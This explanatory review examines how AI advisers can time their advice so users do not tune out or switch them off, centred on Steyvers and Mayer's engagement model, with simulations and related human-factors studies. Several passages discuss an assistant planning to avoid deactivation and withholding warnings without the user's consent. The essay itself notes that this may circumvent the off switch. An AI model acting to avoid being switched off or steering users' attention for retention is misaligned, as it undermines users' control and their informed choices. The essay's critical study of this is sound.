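# Short-term accuracy and long-term use in AI assistants: planning for users who disengage or switch the system off

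## How a helpful assistant comes to be ignored or switched off

Many AI assistants advise a person who is busy with something else. A car warns its driver of an obstacle, hospital software flags a risky prescription, and a code editor proposes the next line. The person can ignore the advice and usually turn the assistant off, so the assistant can improve a decision only if the person is still paying attention to it when the decision comes up. Advice that helps a little today can make the person pay less attention to later advice. Research on this problem draws on the older fields of how people work with automated equipment and the mathematics of making decisions in sequence.

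*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a driver whose car repeatedly warns her of a collision as she pulls into her garage at home, which she has done countless times. Suppose the sensors are right and the wall is close. She can see the wall and has already slowed down, so the warnings are redundant advice, meaning advice on a decision the user would have got right alone. After some weeks she stops looking at the display when it beeps. Then one evening she reverses into an unfamiliar underground car park, where a low concrete post stands behind the car, out of her view. The system beeps exactly as it does at home, so she assumes the warning is redundant again and hits the post.

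Steyvers and Mayer call this loss of sensitivity by its common name, "alert fatigue." In their other example, an AI adviser explains basic financial principles to an experienced investor, who comes to value the adviser less and later ignores its good advice in an unfamiliar situation.

In both examples, the harm depends on the user applying a lesson from one situation to another. The driver learned in her garage that the beeps were worthless, and she applied that lesson in the car park. If she had learned that they were worthless at home but worth heeding elsewhere, the warnings at home would have annoyed her but done no other harm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on when people rely on machines, use "specificity" to mean how far trust attaches to a particular component or aspect of a system. The more specific a driver's trust, the less an assistant gains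 by withholding warnings in the garage.

### Deactivation, disuse and disengagement

The driver's warning system was still on when she hit the post, so a count of switched-off systems would not have included her case. Deactivation means that the user turns the assistant off, temporarily or permanently. Disuse means that the user neglects an assistant that would have helped, whether or not it is switched on. Disengagement means that the user gradually pays less attention to the assistant's advice, which may lead to disuse or deactivation.

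"Disuse" in this technical sense goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which describes how people deal with automation in four terms. "Use" means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. They call switching it off "disengagement", a narrower meaning than the gradual one above. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is "neglect or underutilization". "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it, which can promote misuse and disuse.

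*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, holds that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Failing to rely on it in that case is disuse, and relying on it when ignoring it would bring the better result is misuse. By this standard, a person who turns off a bad assistant has done nothing wrong.

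Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and often traced them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Parasuraman and Hancock, in *Using Signal Detection Theory and Bayesian Analysis to Design Parameters*, worked out the consequence for collision warnings in cars. Their hypothetical system detects 99.23% of impending collisions and sounds falsely in only 0.5% of harmless situations. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, then 100,000 situations contain 100 dangerous ones, of which the system catches about 99. The remaining 99,900 produce about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in six is therefore true, or one in fifty if danger is ten times rarer. Parasuraman and Hancock observe that people tend to ignore such systems much of the time, and often turn an alarm off before checking whether it was false.

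Better sensors reduce false alarms, but they don't help the driver in her garage. Drivers also avoid most impending collisions on their own, so even a true alarm on the road often reaches someone who is already braking. Steyvers and Mayer assume in their model that the advice is never wrong, and attention still falls whenever the advice is redundant.

### The cost of a warning in two steps

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the driver parks twice, first at home and then in the unfamiliar car park, scoring 1 each time she parks cleanly and 0 each time she scrapes the car. Without help, she parks cleanly 98% of the time at home and 60% of the time in the car park. When she follows a warning, she always parks cleanly. Her adherence, the probability that she follows a piece of advice, starts at 100%. A warning at home lowers it to 60%.

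If the assistant warns her at home, she follows the next warning with probability 0.6 and otherwise parks on her own, so her expected result in the car park is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

| Assistant's choice in the garage | Result at home | Result in the car park | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| Withhold the warning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

An assistant with a myopic objective counts only the result of the present decision, so it warns her at home because 1.00 is more than 0.98. It gains 0.02 there and loses 0.16 in the car park. An assistant that maximises the total stays silent at home. Both warn her in the car park, since there is no later decision to save her attention for.

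The textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with machines that learn from rewards, makes the general point in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*: an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward can cut itself off from later ones and end with less. Between the myopic objective and the plain total lies a whole range of objectives, which differ in the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

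R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts; as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. In the parking example, silence is the better choice when 0.98 + γ exceeds 1.00 + 0.84γ, which holds for every γ above 0.125. Even an assistant that gives the future little weight should keep quiet in this garage.

With other numbers, the assistant should give the warning at home. If that warning lowered adherence only to 95%, the expected result in the car park would fall by 0.02. This equals the gain at home, so silence would not be worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. If the driver instead scraped her own garage wall one time in five, and all else stayed as before, a warning there would gain 0.20 immediately, and the assistant should give it. Whether silence is better therefore depends on how well people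 do alone and how fast their attention wears down, both of which researchers have to measure.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. The discounted sum of rewards equals the expected total reward, without discounting, of a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the run has a 5% chance of ending at each decision and lasts twenty decisions on average. This chance doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so it can represent a driver selling her car. A model has to represent separately the risk that a driver switches the system off because it beeps too often, since the assistant's own actions raise that risk.

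### Planning when the user's attention is hidden

A Markov decision process extends the two-step example to any number of steps. At each step, the agent, here the assistant, is in a state that describes where the driver is parking and how attentive she is. It takes an action, such as warning her or staying silent, and receives a reward, which is a single number that scores the result. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, ten weeks of useless beeps affect the driver's next reaction, and the state includes their effect as her current level of attention. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. Here, the policy is an advice policy, which determines when the assistant speaks.

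One of Sutton and Barto's teaching examples closely resembles the parking example. A battery-powered robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Active search brings in the most cans but drains the battery, while waiting for someone to bring a can uses no charge. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing. It loses three points for a rescue and earns one for each can. A robot that considered only the cans from its next stretch of work would search too readily. In the parking example, redundant warnings use up the driver's attention much as searching drains the battery, and staying silent in the garage preserves it.

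Unlike the robot, which can read its battery level, the car has no sensor that measures how far the driver still heeds its warnings. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases. The agent receives an observation, which is a clue to the state, and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It updates the belief by the ordinary rules of probability after every action and observation. The policy chooses actions based on the belief because the agent can't observe the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that can mistake one corridor or corner of an office building for another, so it has to work out its position from what it has done and seen so far.

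Suppose the driver is equally likely to heed warnings or ignore them. The system warns her in the unfamiliar car park, and she parks cleanly. A driver who heeds warnings would certainly do so, and one who ignores them would do so 60% of the time, so the probability that she heeds them rises from 50% to 62.5%. The same warning and clean parking in her own garage would raise it only to 50.5%, because she parks well there either way. A redundant warning therefore uses up attention and gives almost no information about how much is left. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. Steyvers and Mayer used a POMDP to model a user who tires of unneeded advice. In their model, the assistant observes the situation and whether each decision is correct, but it cannot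 observe the user's engagement.

### Use and usefulness

Keeping users' attention on an assistant is worthwhile only where the assistant does some good. Whether people use it is separate from whether it helps them, so there are four possible combinations.

A parking assistant is both used and useful when a driver hears its beep in an unfamiliar car park and stops before hitting a post. A driver loses nothing by switching the beeps off to park at home, where they don't help her, if she switches them on again afterwards.

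People can also use an assistant that is useless or harmful. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Dzindolet and colleagues report a milder version from the laboratory. Participants judged whether a soldier was hidden in each of about 200 photographs of terrain, shown for three quarters of a second each, after a computer aid had displayed its own verdict. They erred on 27% of the pictures that the aid had got wrong and 13% of those it had got right, which the researchers interpreted as a stronger tendency towards misuse than towards disuse.

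The remaining case is disuse in the strict sense, in which people don't use an aid that would help them. A change in procedure was enough to produce it. In related experiments, participants saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the aid's, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid performed far better than they did, 81% still chose their own decisions. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves, and better timing of the advice would not necessarily remove that distrust.

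A model of disengagement is meant to prevent this last case, in which people neglect an assistant that would have helped them. It should not be used to prolong harmful use or to win back a driver who was right to switch off. Retention measures continued use without regard to benefit, so it does not distinguish between these cases, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* would count as satisfied users. Steyvers and Mayer's model does not need to distinguish between them because its advice is never wrong and so cannot mislead anyone who follows it, but real assistants make mistakes.

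The four cases also apply more easily to single decisions than to whole products. The same parking system is useful to a driver in a car park but useless in her garage. If she turns it off for good because of the garage, she also loses its help in the car park. An assistant that stays silent in the garage can spare her the useless advice and still help her in the car park. Models and measurements are needed to determine when staying silent leads to enough later help to justify withholding advice now.

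Whether the system should reason about this itself is a separate question. In the parking example, staying silent at home leaves the driver with two scrapes in a hundred that a warning would have prevented, and nobody asked her whether she accepts them. The off switch also protects her from a bad assistant, and a system that plans to avoid being switched off may circumvent that protection. The driver could make the choice instead, since many of the collision-warning systems that Parasuraman and Hancock studied let drivers set the warning distance themselves.

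## A model in which unneeded advice costs the user's attention

Steyvers and Mayer note that earlier frameworks for deciding when a computer should interrupt someone need an explicit penalty for over-advising. Some recent frameworks still have one. For example, the assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) weighs its usefulness against a penalty for intervening. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, which has no such penalty, redundant advice makes the user less likely to follow later advice, and she may then make a mistake that the later advice would have prevented.

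### A single decision

The user makes a series of decisions, each correct or incorrect, in contexts that are either familiar, like the driver's own garage, or unfamiliar, like the strange car park. Working alone, the user decides correctly with probability α_H in a familiar context and α_L in an unfamiliar one, where H and L stand for high and low familiarity. In their main simulation, Steyvers and Mayer set α_H to 1 and α_L to 0.3. The context switches at each step with probability φ, which they set to 0.1, so a run of familiar or unfamiliar contexts lasts ten decisions on average. The two kinds of context are equally common in the long run.

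The assistant either advises or stays silent, and its advice is never wrong. The user follows it with probability θ, her engagement state, which is a number between 0 and 1. If she follows the advice, her decision is correct. If she ignores it, she decides as she would have done alone. For a user with solo accuracy α, the chance of a correct decision under advice is therefore

α + (1 − α)θ

At θ = 0.5, advice in an unfamiliar context raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.65. In a familiar context, 1 − α_H is zero, so advice cannot raise the chance.

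### How engagement rises and falls

Five rules determine how each decision changes θ, depending on whether the assistant gave advice, whether the user was right, and whether she would have been right on her own.

| Assistant | Outcome | New engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | User is right and would have been right alone | θ(1 − η) |
| Advises | User follows the advice, is right, and would have been wrong alone | θ + (1 − θ)η |
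| Advises | User ignores the advice and is wrong | θ + (1 − θ)η |
| Stays silent | User is right | θ |
| Stays silent | User is wrong | θ + (1 − θ)η |

The rate η, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of each change. In the main simulation η is 0.3, so redundant advice removes 30% of the user's current engagement, and each increase closes 30% of the gap between her engagement and 1.

Suppose the driver's engagement starts at θ = 0.8. A warning in her own garage is redundant, so θ falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, whether or not she follows it. She then drives into the unfamiliar car park, and the system warns her about the post. With probability 0.56 she follows the warning and parks cleanly; otherwise she ignores it and hits the post. In both cases θ rises to 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.692, which is still below the 0.8 she had before the redundant warning.

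Long runs of redundant advice lower engagement much more. Ten garage warnings in a row reduce it from full to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A single mistake then raises it to 32%, so recovery is quick.

Engagement rises after every mistake, even when the assistant gave no advice, and silence never lowers it. A user who never receives advice would therefore become more and more willing to follow it.

### What the assistant maximises

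The assistant receives a reward of 1 for each correct decision the user makes and 0 for each incorrect one. It maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. It receives no extra reward when the user accepts its advice. Protecting the user's engagement can increase the sum only because an engaged user will make more correct decisions later, when she needs help.

If the reward were engagement itself, θ, the best policy would be to give no advice, since silence never lowers engagement and each mistake the user makes alone raises it. The user would end up highly engaged but correct only 65% of the time, the average of her solo accuracies of 100% and 30%. That is the lowest accuracy of any policy Steyvers and Mayer simulated at these settings.

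They compare the assistant's restraint to the off-switch problem, in which a machine must decide whether to let a person shut it down. In their model, however, the user cannot switch the assistant off, and "off" in the equations means that the assistant chooses to withhold advice.

### Planning without seeing engagement

Since θ is hidden, the assistant has to estimate the user's engagement from her decisions. Suppose the assistant is certain that θ is 0.5 and advises her in an unfamiliar context. The advice is never wrong, so if she then errs, she must have ignored it. Her engagement must therefore have risen to 0.65.

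The assistant learns less from a correct decision. With probability 0.3, she would have been right alone, so the advice was redundant and her engagement fell to 0.35. With probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, she would have been wrong alone but followed the advice, and her engagement rose to 0.65. The assistant can't tell these two cases apart. After seeing a correct decision, it should assign a 46% probability to her engagement being 0.35 and 54% to it being 0.65, and carry both possibilities into the next step.

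To keep this manageable, Steyvers and Mayer divide the range of θ into 20 bins. With two contexts, two possible decisions and two possible responses to advice, this makes 160 combinations. The assistant then chooses an action by forward search. It simulates each action and every observation that could follow, updates its belief, and repeats this up to a fixed number of steps, adding up the discounted rewards. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

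With two actions and four possible observations, each step of the search multiplies the number of branches by eight, so a search five steps deep has 32,768 branches. The paper does not state the search depth or the number of simulated runs behind its averages, which makes the results harder to reproduce exactly.

### What happens if the assistant always speaks

Steyvers and Mayer simulate an assistant that always gives advice, but they do not derive its long-run effect. The five rules give it in a few lines of arithmetic. Take a user who is right with probability α in every context. With probability α the advice is redundant and θ changes by −ηθ. With probability 1 − α she would have been wrong, and θ changes by η(1 − θ), whether she follows the advice or ignores it. The expected change is

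−αηθ + (1 − α)η(1 − θ) = η[(1 − α) − θ]

The expected change is zero when θ equals 1 − α, so engagement settles on average at the user's own error rate. Putting this value into the formula for accuracy under advice gives

α + (1 − α)(1 − α) = 1 − α + α²

A user who is right 90% of the time alone ends up following a perfect adviser 10% of the time, and reaches only 91%.

| Accuracy alone | Long-run engagement | Accuracy with constant perfect advice |
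|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |

Constant advice thus prevents only a share 1 − α of the errors that the user would make alone. That share is seven in ten for someone who is usually wrong and one in ten for someone who is usually right, so competent users lose the largest share of the adviser's potential benefit. The rate η affects how fast engagement settles, but not its long-run level. At η = 0.3, the average distance from that level halves about every two decisions.

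In this model, better timing cannot take the 90% user well beyond 91% if she is equally accurate on every decision, because attention saved on one decision would go to another where she needs help no more than on the first. Timing can improve on constant advice only if she needs help more on some decisions than on others and the assistant can tell which.

### When silence is worth more than advice

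Compared with silence, advice raises the chance that the present decision is correct by (1 − α)θ and lowers the user's engagement by ηαθ on average. At η = 0.3, the two amounts for a familiar context are as follows.

| Solo accuracy in the familiar context | Immediate gain from advice | Engagement lost compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30θ | 0.21θ |
| 0.8 | 0.20θ | 0.24θ |
| 0.9 | 0.10θ | 0.27θ |
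| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30θ |

Both columns are proportional to θ. The average effect of every rule is also linear in θ, so a unit of engagement is worth the same to the assistant whether the user has a lot of it or a little. So θ cancels out of the comparison. Whether to speak depends on the context, and an assistant that recognises the context could follow the best policy without estimating the user's engagement.

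This result is odd for a model whose main purpose is to infer a hidden mental state. It arises because the five rules are simple, and the estimate would matter again if a rule made users leave for good when their engagement fell too low. The published simulations are consistent with this result. In every setting that Steyvers and Mayer report, the planning assistant advised either on all of the decisions or on about half of them, the share of unfamiliar contexts.

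### The simulations

Steyvers and Mayer illustrate the model with 100 decisions in which the context changes every 20 steps. The planning assistant has no information that the changes are regular. It gives advice only in unfamiliar contexts, and its user decides correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% without advice.

These percentages come from one illustrative run and depend heavily on chance. Three of the five blocks must have been familiar, so an unassisted user would on average get all 60 decisions right there and 12 of the 40 elsewhere, or 72% in total. The simulated user was lucky to reach 77%. The paper's table of simulated accuracies is better evidence. Steyvers and Mayer change one parameter at a time in it and leave the others at their default values.

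| Setting | Optimal timing | Always on | Always off | Share of decisions with advice under optimal timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% | 0.50 |
| α_H = 0.7 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 50.1% | 1.00 |
| α_H = 0.8 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% | 1.00 |
| α_H = 0.9 | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| α_L = 0 | 92.8% | 87.5% | 50.5% | 0.50 |
| α_L = 0.7 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 0.50 |
| η = 0.1 | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% | 0.50 |
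| η = 0.5 | 86.4% | 84.9% | 65.1% | 0.50 |
| φ = 0.05 | 87.6% | 85.5% | 64.1% | 0.51 |
| φ = 0.3 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 0.50 |
| φ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% | 0.49 |

In this simulation, most of the benefit comes from giving advice at all. At the default settings, constant advice adds 18.5 percentage points over no advice, and withholding advice at the right times adds another 3.

Choosing when to speak gives no advantage when α_H is 0.7 or 0.8. The user errs often enough in familiar contexts that a warning is worth the attention it uses up, so the planning assistant speaks every time. Silence in familiar contexts becomes the better choice when α_H is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. The advantage is also small when α_L is 0.7, because the user needs less help in unfamiliar contexts. It is largest, at 6.1 points, when η is 0.1. At that value, if the assistant keeps talking through a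 familiar stretch, the user pays little attention at the start of the next unfamiliar stretch and takes a long time to recover.

The advantage almost disappears at φ = 0.5, where each context is a fresh coin toss. Steyvers and Mayer had expected slow switching to favour the planning assistant, but they found no clear confirmation and concluded that the switching rate has little effect on accuracy. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the planning assistant's accuracy falls from 87.6% to 77.1% as φ rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

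A possible explanation is that the simulated assistant acts on the last context it saw, though this is inferred from the numbers and the paper does not state it. In the paper's text, the assistant observes the context at each step, but in the formal definition the observation comes after the action, as is usual in a POMDP. An assistant built to that definition would choose before learning whether the context had just changed, so it would miss the first decision of every unfamiliar stretch and give one redundant warning at the start of every familiar stretch.

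If the assistant knew the current context, it would speak only in unfamiliar contexts, where the user's engagement would settle at 0.7 and her accuracy at 79%. In familiar contexts, she is always right and her engagement would not change. The equations would then give an average accuracy of 89.5% at any switching rate, above the published 86.6% for the default settings. If the assistant acts on the last context instead, they give 86.0% at those settings, which is much closer. At φ = 0.05 they give 87.7%, against a published 87.6%. With α_L = 0 they give 92.1%, against a published 92.8%, while knowing the current context would give 100%.

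The inference fits less well when contexts change quickly, so it doesn't explain the whole table. At φ = 0.5, acting on the last context gives 74.8% against the published 77.1%, and an assistant with no better information ought to speak all the time, but the simulated one did not. If the inference is right about the slower settings, the paper understates what timing could achieve for an assistant that can identify the present situation, such as a car that recognises its owner's garage.

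### One engagement state for every context

The user in the model has a single θ for both the garage and the car park, so what she learns in one place carries over completely to the other. The advantage of good timing depends on this. If she kept a separate θ for each context, constant warnings would ruin her attention at home but leave it at 0.7 in unfamiliar places. At the default settings, she would then reach 89.5% with an assistant that always warned her, the same as with one that timed its silence perfectly. Real users probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

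Steyvers and Mayer say they have no behavioural data and leave tests of their assumptions to future research. Several experiments are relevant to those assumptions, although most were designed to answer other questions.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

If a user is right 90% of the time and her adviser only 80%, she does better to ignore it unless she can tell when it is right, so becoming less engaged protects her. The five rules don't cover a user who follows bad advice and regrets it. The laboratory task in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025) itself used an assistant that was right only 80% of the time.

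Designers also can't count on people to stop following an unhelpful adviser. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback and rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Without feedback, participants' reliance on an adviser did not depend on its quality. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice discouraged people from suspending judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accurate answers.

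To cover such cases, the model would need a probability that the advice is wrong and at least one more rule for how θ changes when it is.

### Redundant advice that people welcome

The model centres on the rule that redundant advice lowers engagement, but *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found nearly the opposite. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their partner again. For each event, they made a prediction, saw a machine's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The first 20 events were ones most people felt confident about, and the researchers set the machine to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. They kept the machine's accuracy at 70% in all three groups and gave participants no feedback.

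On ten harder events that followed, the 301 participants relied more on the machine if it had agreed with them more often before. A confident user would find agreement redundant, so the first rule would predict less reliance. Participants instead seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the machine was competent. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the machine's accuracy on the first 20 events. After that, reliance varied with the accuracy figure and no longer with the level of agreement.

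The experiment compares agreement with disagreement, whereas a test of the model would compare agreement with silence. Participants also expected and received a prediction on every task, so the advice didn't interrupt them. Lu and Yin's result therefore doesn't refute the first rule for a car that beeps at a busy driver, but it does suggest that some redundant advice builds trust early on, when users don't yet know how good the assistant is.

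People also seek help they do not need. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said on average that they would use AI on 33% of the tasks, but people given the option used it on 47%, and the gap was larger on the easy versions. Mayer and Steyvers also report that people took too much advice on easy trials and too little on hard ones. Someone who asks for help with an easy task may not mind receiving it, so the first rule is more plausible for advice that arrives unasked and takes up time.

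### What silence does to the user

In the model, the assistant's silence never lowers the user's engagement, which stays the same if she is right and rises if she is wrong. The assumed rise is questionable, because a driver who hits a post while her warning system stays quiet may well conclude that the system is broken.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) directly tested the effect of withholding advice in an online experiment on personal finance decisions. The system gave no advice in some cases, and the researchers clearly told participants that this would happen. This led people who considered themselves experts to accept more of its advice, while those who rated their own expertise low tended to accept less.

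The gain among self-described experts supports Steyvers and Mayer's example of the seasoned investor who tires of basic explanations. For the less confident group, silence may have a drawback that the rules leave out. That group may include many of the people who most need the advice. The experiment combined silence with an explanation of the policy, so it can't show what effect silence would have had without the explanation.

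### Users who misjudge what they would have done alone

Steyvers and Mayer assume that the user can tell what she would have decided without the advice. This is reasonable for a driver in her own garage, but much less so for someone who has followed advice on a hard problem without ever working out her own answer.

Suppose a user never realises when following advice has saved her from a mistake, and treats that advice as redundant, but still notices her mistakes when she ignores advice. Under constant advice, similar arithmetic to before gives a long-run engagement of (1 − α)/(2 − α) instead of 1 − α. For a user who is right 30% of the time alone, engagement settles at 41% instead of 70%, and her accuracy with perfect advice falls from 79% to 59%. An assistant could therefore lose her attention even if she needed every piece of its advice.

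*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) provides evidence that people make this kind of mistake. It found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI system. A tutorial improved their self-assessment and made their reliance more appropriate. But among people who had underestimated themselves, reliance and performance got worse after the tutorial as their self-assessment became more accurate.

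Other evidence is less direct. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. They misjudged their performance with help, whereas the user in the model has to judge her performance without it. People who misjudge how well they do with help may also misjudge how well they would do without it, but the study doesn't establish this.

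Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, come closest to testing the update rules on data. They recorded 245 people as each judged whether 20 strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right about 15 of the 20, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. The researchers fitted a model with a hidden level of trust (low, medium or high) to these choices. It was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting whether individuals would accept the next recommendation, which suggests that a hidden state of this kind is useful for describing people.

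Li and colleagues' estimates support the five rules only in part. When participants had rejected a recommendation, their trust was slightly more likely to rise if the recommendation was correct than if it was wrong. This agrees with the rule for users who ignore advice and err. When participants had accepted a recommendation, their trust was less likely to fall if the recommendation was correct, but no more likely to rise. Steyvers and Mayer's rule for useful advice predicts a rise in some of these cases. However, Li and colleagues did not ask participants to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, so their data don't show whether correct advice was useful or redundant.

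### No way to leave for good

Steyvers and Mayer write in their abstract that the framework aims to avoid actions that could lead the user to deactivate the AI. The abstract of a conference version, *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* (Steyvers, Mayer and Ayoub, 2025), refers only to disengagement, which describes the equations better because nobody in the model can turn the assistant off. Engagement can approach zero but never reaches it, and the user's next mistake always restores some of it.

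Steyvers and Mayer suggest one possible extension in which users disengage permanently once their engagement falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.1 and η = 0.3, seven redundant warnings in a row would push a fully engaged user below it, and familiar stretches last ten decisions on average. With an assistant that always speaks, she would soon disengage, and her accuracy would then be 65% instead of 83.6%. An assistant that stayed silent during familiar stretches would keep her engaged far longer, so the advantage of good timing would be several times the 3 points in the table.

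Such a threshold would also give the assistant a reason to estimate θ, since one more warning would matter little to a fully engaged user but could drive away one who was close to leaving. Consistent with this, the later paper *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports that people who had turned advice off were slow to turn it back on, even when it would clearly have helped them.

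## Other ways to count switching off and disuse as a cost

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, unneeded advice is harmful only because the user attends less to later advice. Researchers in interface design, operations research, recommender systems and robotics have modelled the harm in other ways. Some apply a penalty for each interruption. Others assume that people follow only part of the advice they get, that a dissatisfied user may leave for good, or that a machine's successes and failures change how much people trust it. Each choice determines what information the assistant needs about its user and what goes wrong when that information is inaccurate.

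### A price on each interruption

LookOut, a program from Microsoft Research, analysed each email that a user opened and could offer to open her calendar or draft an appointment. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains how it chose between acting, asking and staying silent. It estimated from the text the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. Each possible outcome had a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome was for her. The expected utilities were

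acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

silence: p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

Setting the two equal gives a threshold

p* = C / (B + C)

where B is the utility that acting adds when she wants the service, and C is the utility it removes when she does not. Above p* the program should act, and below it the program should stay silent.

Asking first usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so its utility falls between theirs. The example below uses invented utilities.

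| Program's choice | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The program should then stay silent when p is below 33%, ask between 33% and 80%, and act above 80%. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task. If the utility of an unwanted action falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold for acting rises from 80% to 88%. LookOut let users specify the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

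*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) applies the same reasoning to new-email alerts. An alert is worth sending if the value of seeing the message now, rather than when the user would next have checked, exceeds the expected cost of interrupting her. Suppose a message loses 2 cents of value per minute and she would next check in half an hour, so an immediate alert is worth 60 cents. There is a 70% chance that she is concentrating and a 30% chance that she is browsing. An interruption costs a dollar in the first case and 10 cents in the second, so the expected cost is 73 cents and the alert should wait. A second message of the same kind would raise the value of a joint alert to $1.20, which could justify interrupting her once for both.

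These formulas count the distraction when it happens, but they have no term for a user who has dismissed so many offers that she no longer reads them. LookOut kept learning which messages led a user to use the calendar, which improved its estimate of what she wanted but did not measure whether she still read its offers. If the designer sets the penalty for an unwanted offer too low, the program interrupts too often, and the formula alone does not correct this.

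Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, put a price on advice in a whole sequence of decisions. At each step, the machine either recommends an action or "defers", which means that it withholds advice and the person acts as usual. Each piece of advice has an adherence level, which can depend on the situation and on the action recommended. The machine's reward at each step is

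r − β if it gives advice, and r if it does not

where r is the expected reward from what the person does and β is the price of speaking. A policy that maximises the total gives advice only if this improves the expected total by at least β, compared with staying silent at that step. Chen and colleagues prove a related bound. Wherever the policy speaks, giving that advice and advising as well as possible afterwards is worth at least β more, before any price, than never speaking again.

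Users can set the penalty for giving advice, β, themselves. Chen and colleagues' algorithm first explores the task and then works out near-optimal policies for any β, so changing β requires no new exploration. Since people may not know what a given β means in practice, Chen and colleagues also propose limiting the machine to an average of at most D pieces of advice in a fixed number of steps. The penalty and the limit are closely related, because a higher penalty leads to fewer pieces of advice.

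They tested this on simulated players of a simplified *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One player chased the nearest stars and the other avoided the nearest walls. With β at 0.3 and each star worth 1, the machine mostly left the star-chaser alone in the opening stretch, which had many stars and almost no walls. It mostly left the wall-avoider alone in the middle stretch, which had many walls and few stars. The machine had therefore learned where each player needed help, but the players followed fixed rules and could not tire of advice.

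In the earlier parking example, a warning gained 0.02 in the driver's own garage and 0.40 in the unfamiliar car park. Any β between these two values suppresses the garage warning and keeps the car park warning, just as planning ahead did. However, the attention lost to the garage warning was actually worth 0.16, so if the designer sets β at 0.30, the system also suppresses a warning that gains 0.20, although the driver would be better off with it. A fixed β also penalizes advice that saves her from a mistake as much as advice she didn't need.

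A subtler error is to confuse two meanings of adherence. In Chen and colleagues' equations, a person who does not adhere always does something other than what the machine advised. A driver who brakes 90% of the time without a warning, and whose adherence is 60%, would then brake only 60% of the time after a warning to brake. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, a driver who ignores the warning decides as she would have without it, so the same driver would brake 96% of the time. A designer who measured adherence in one sense and used it in the other could make an assistant withhold advice that would have helped.

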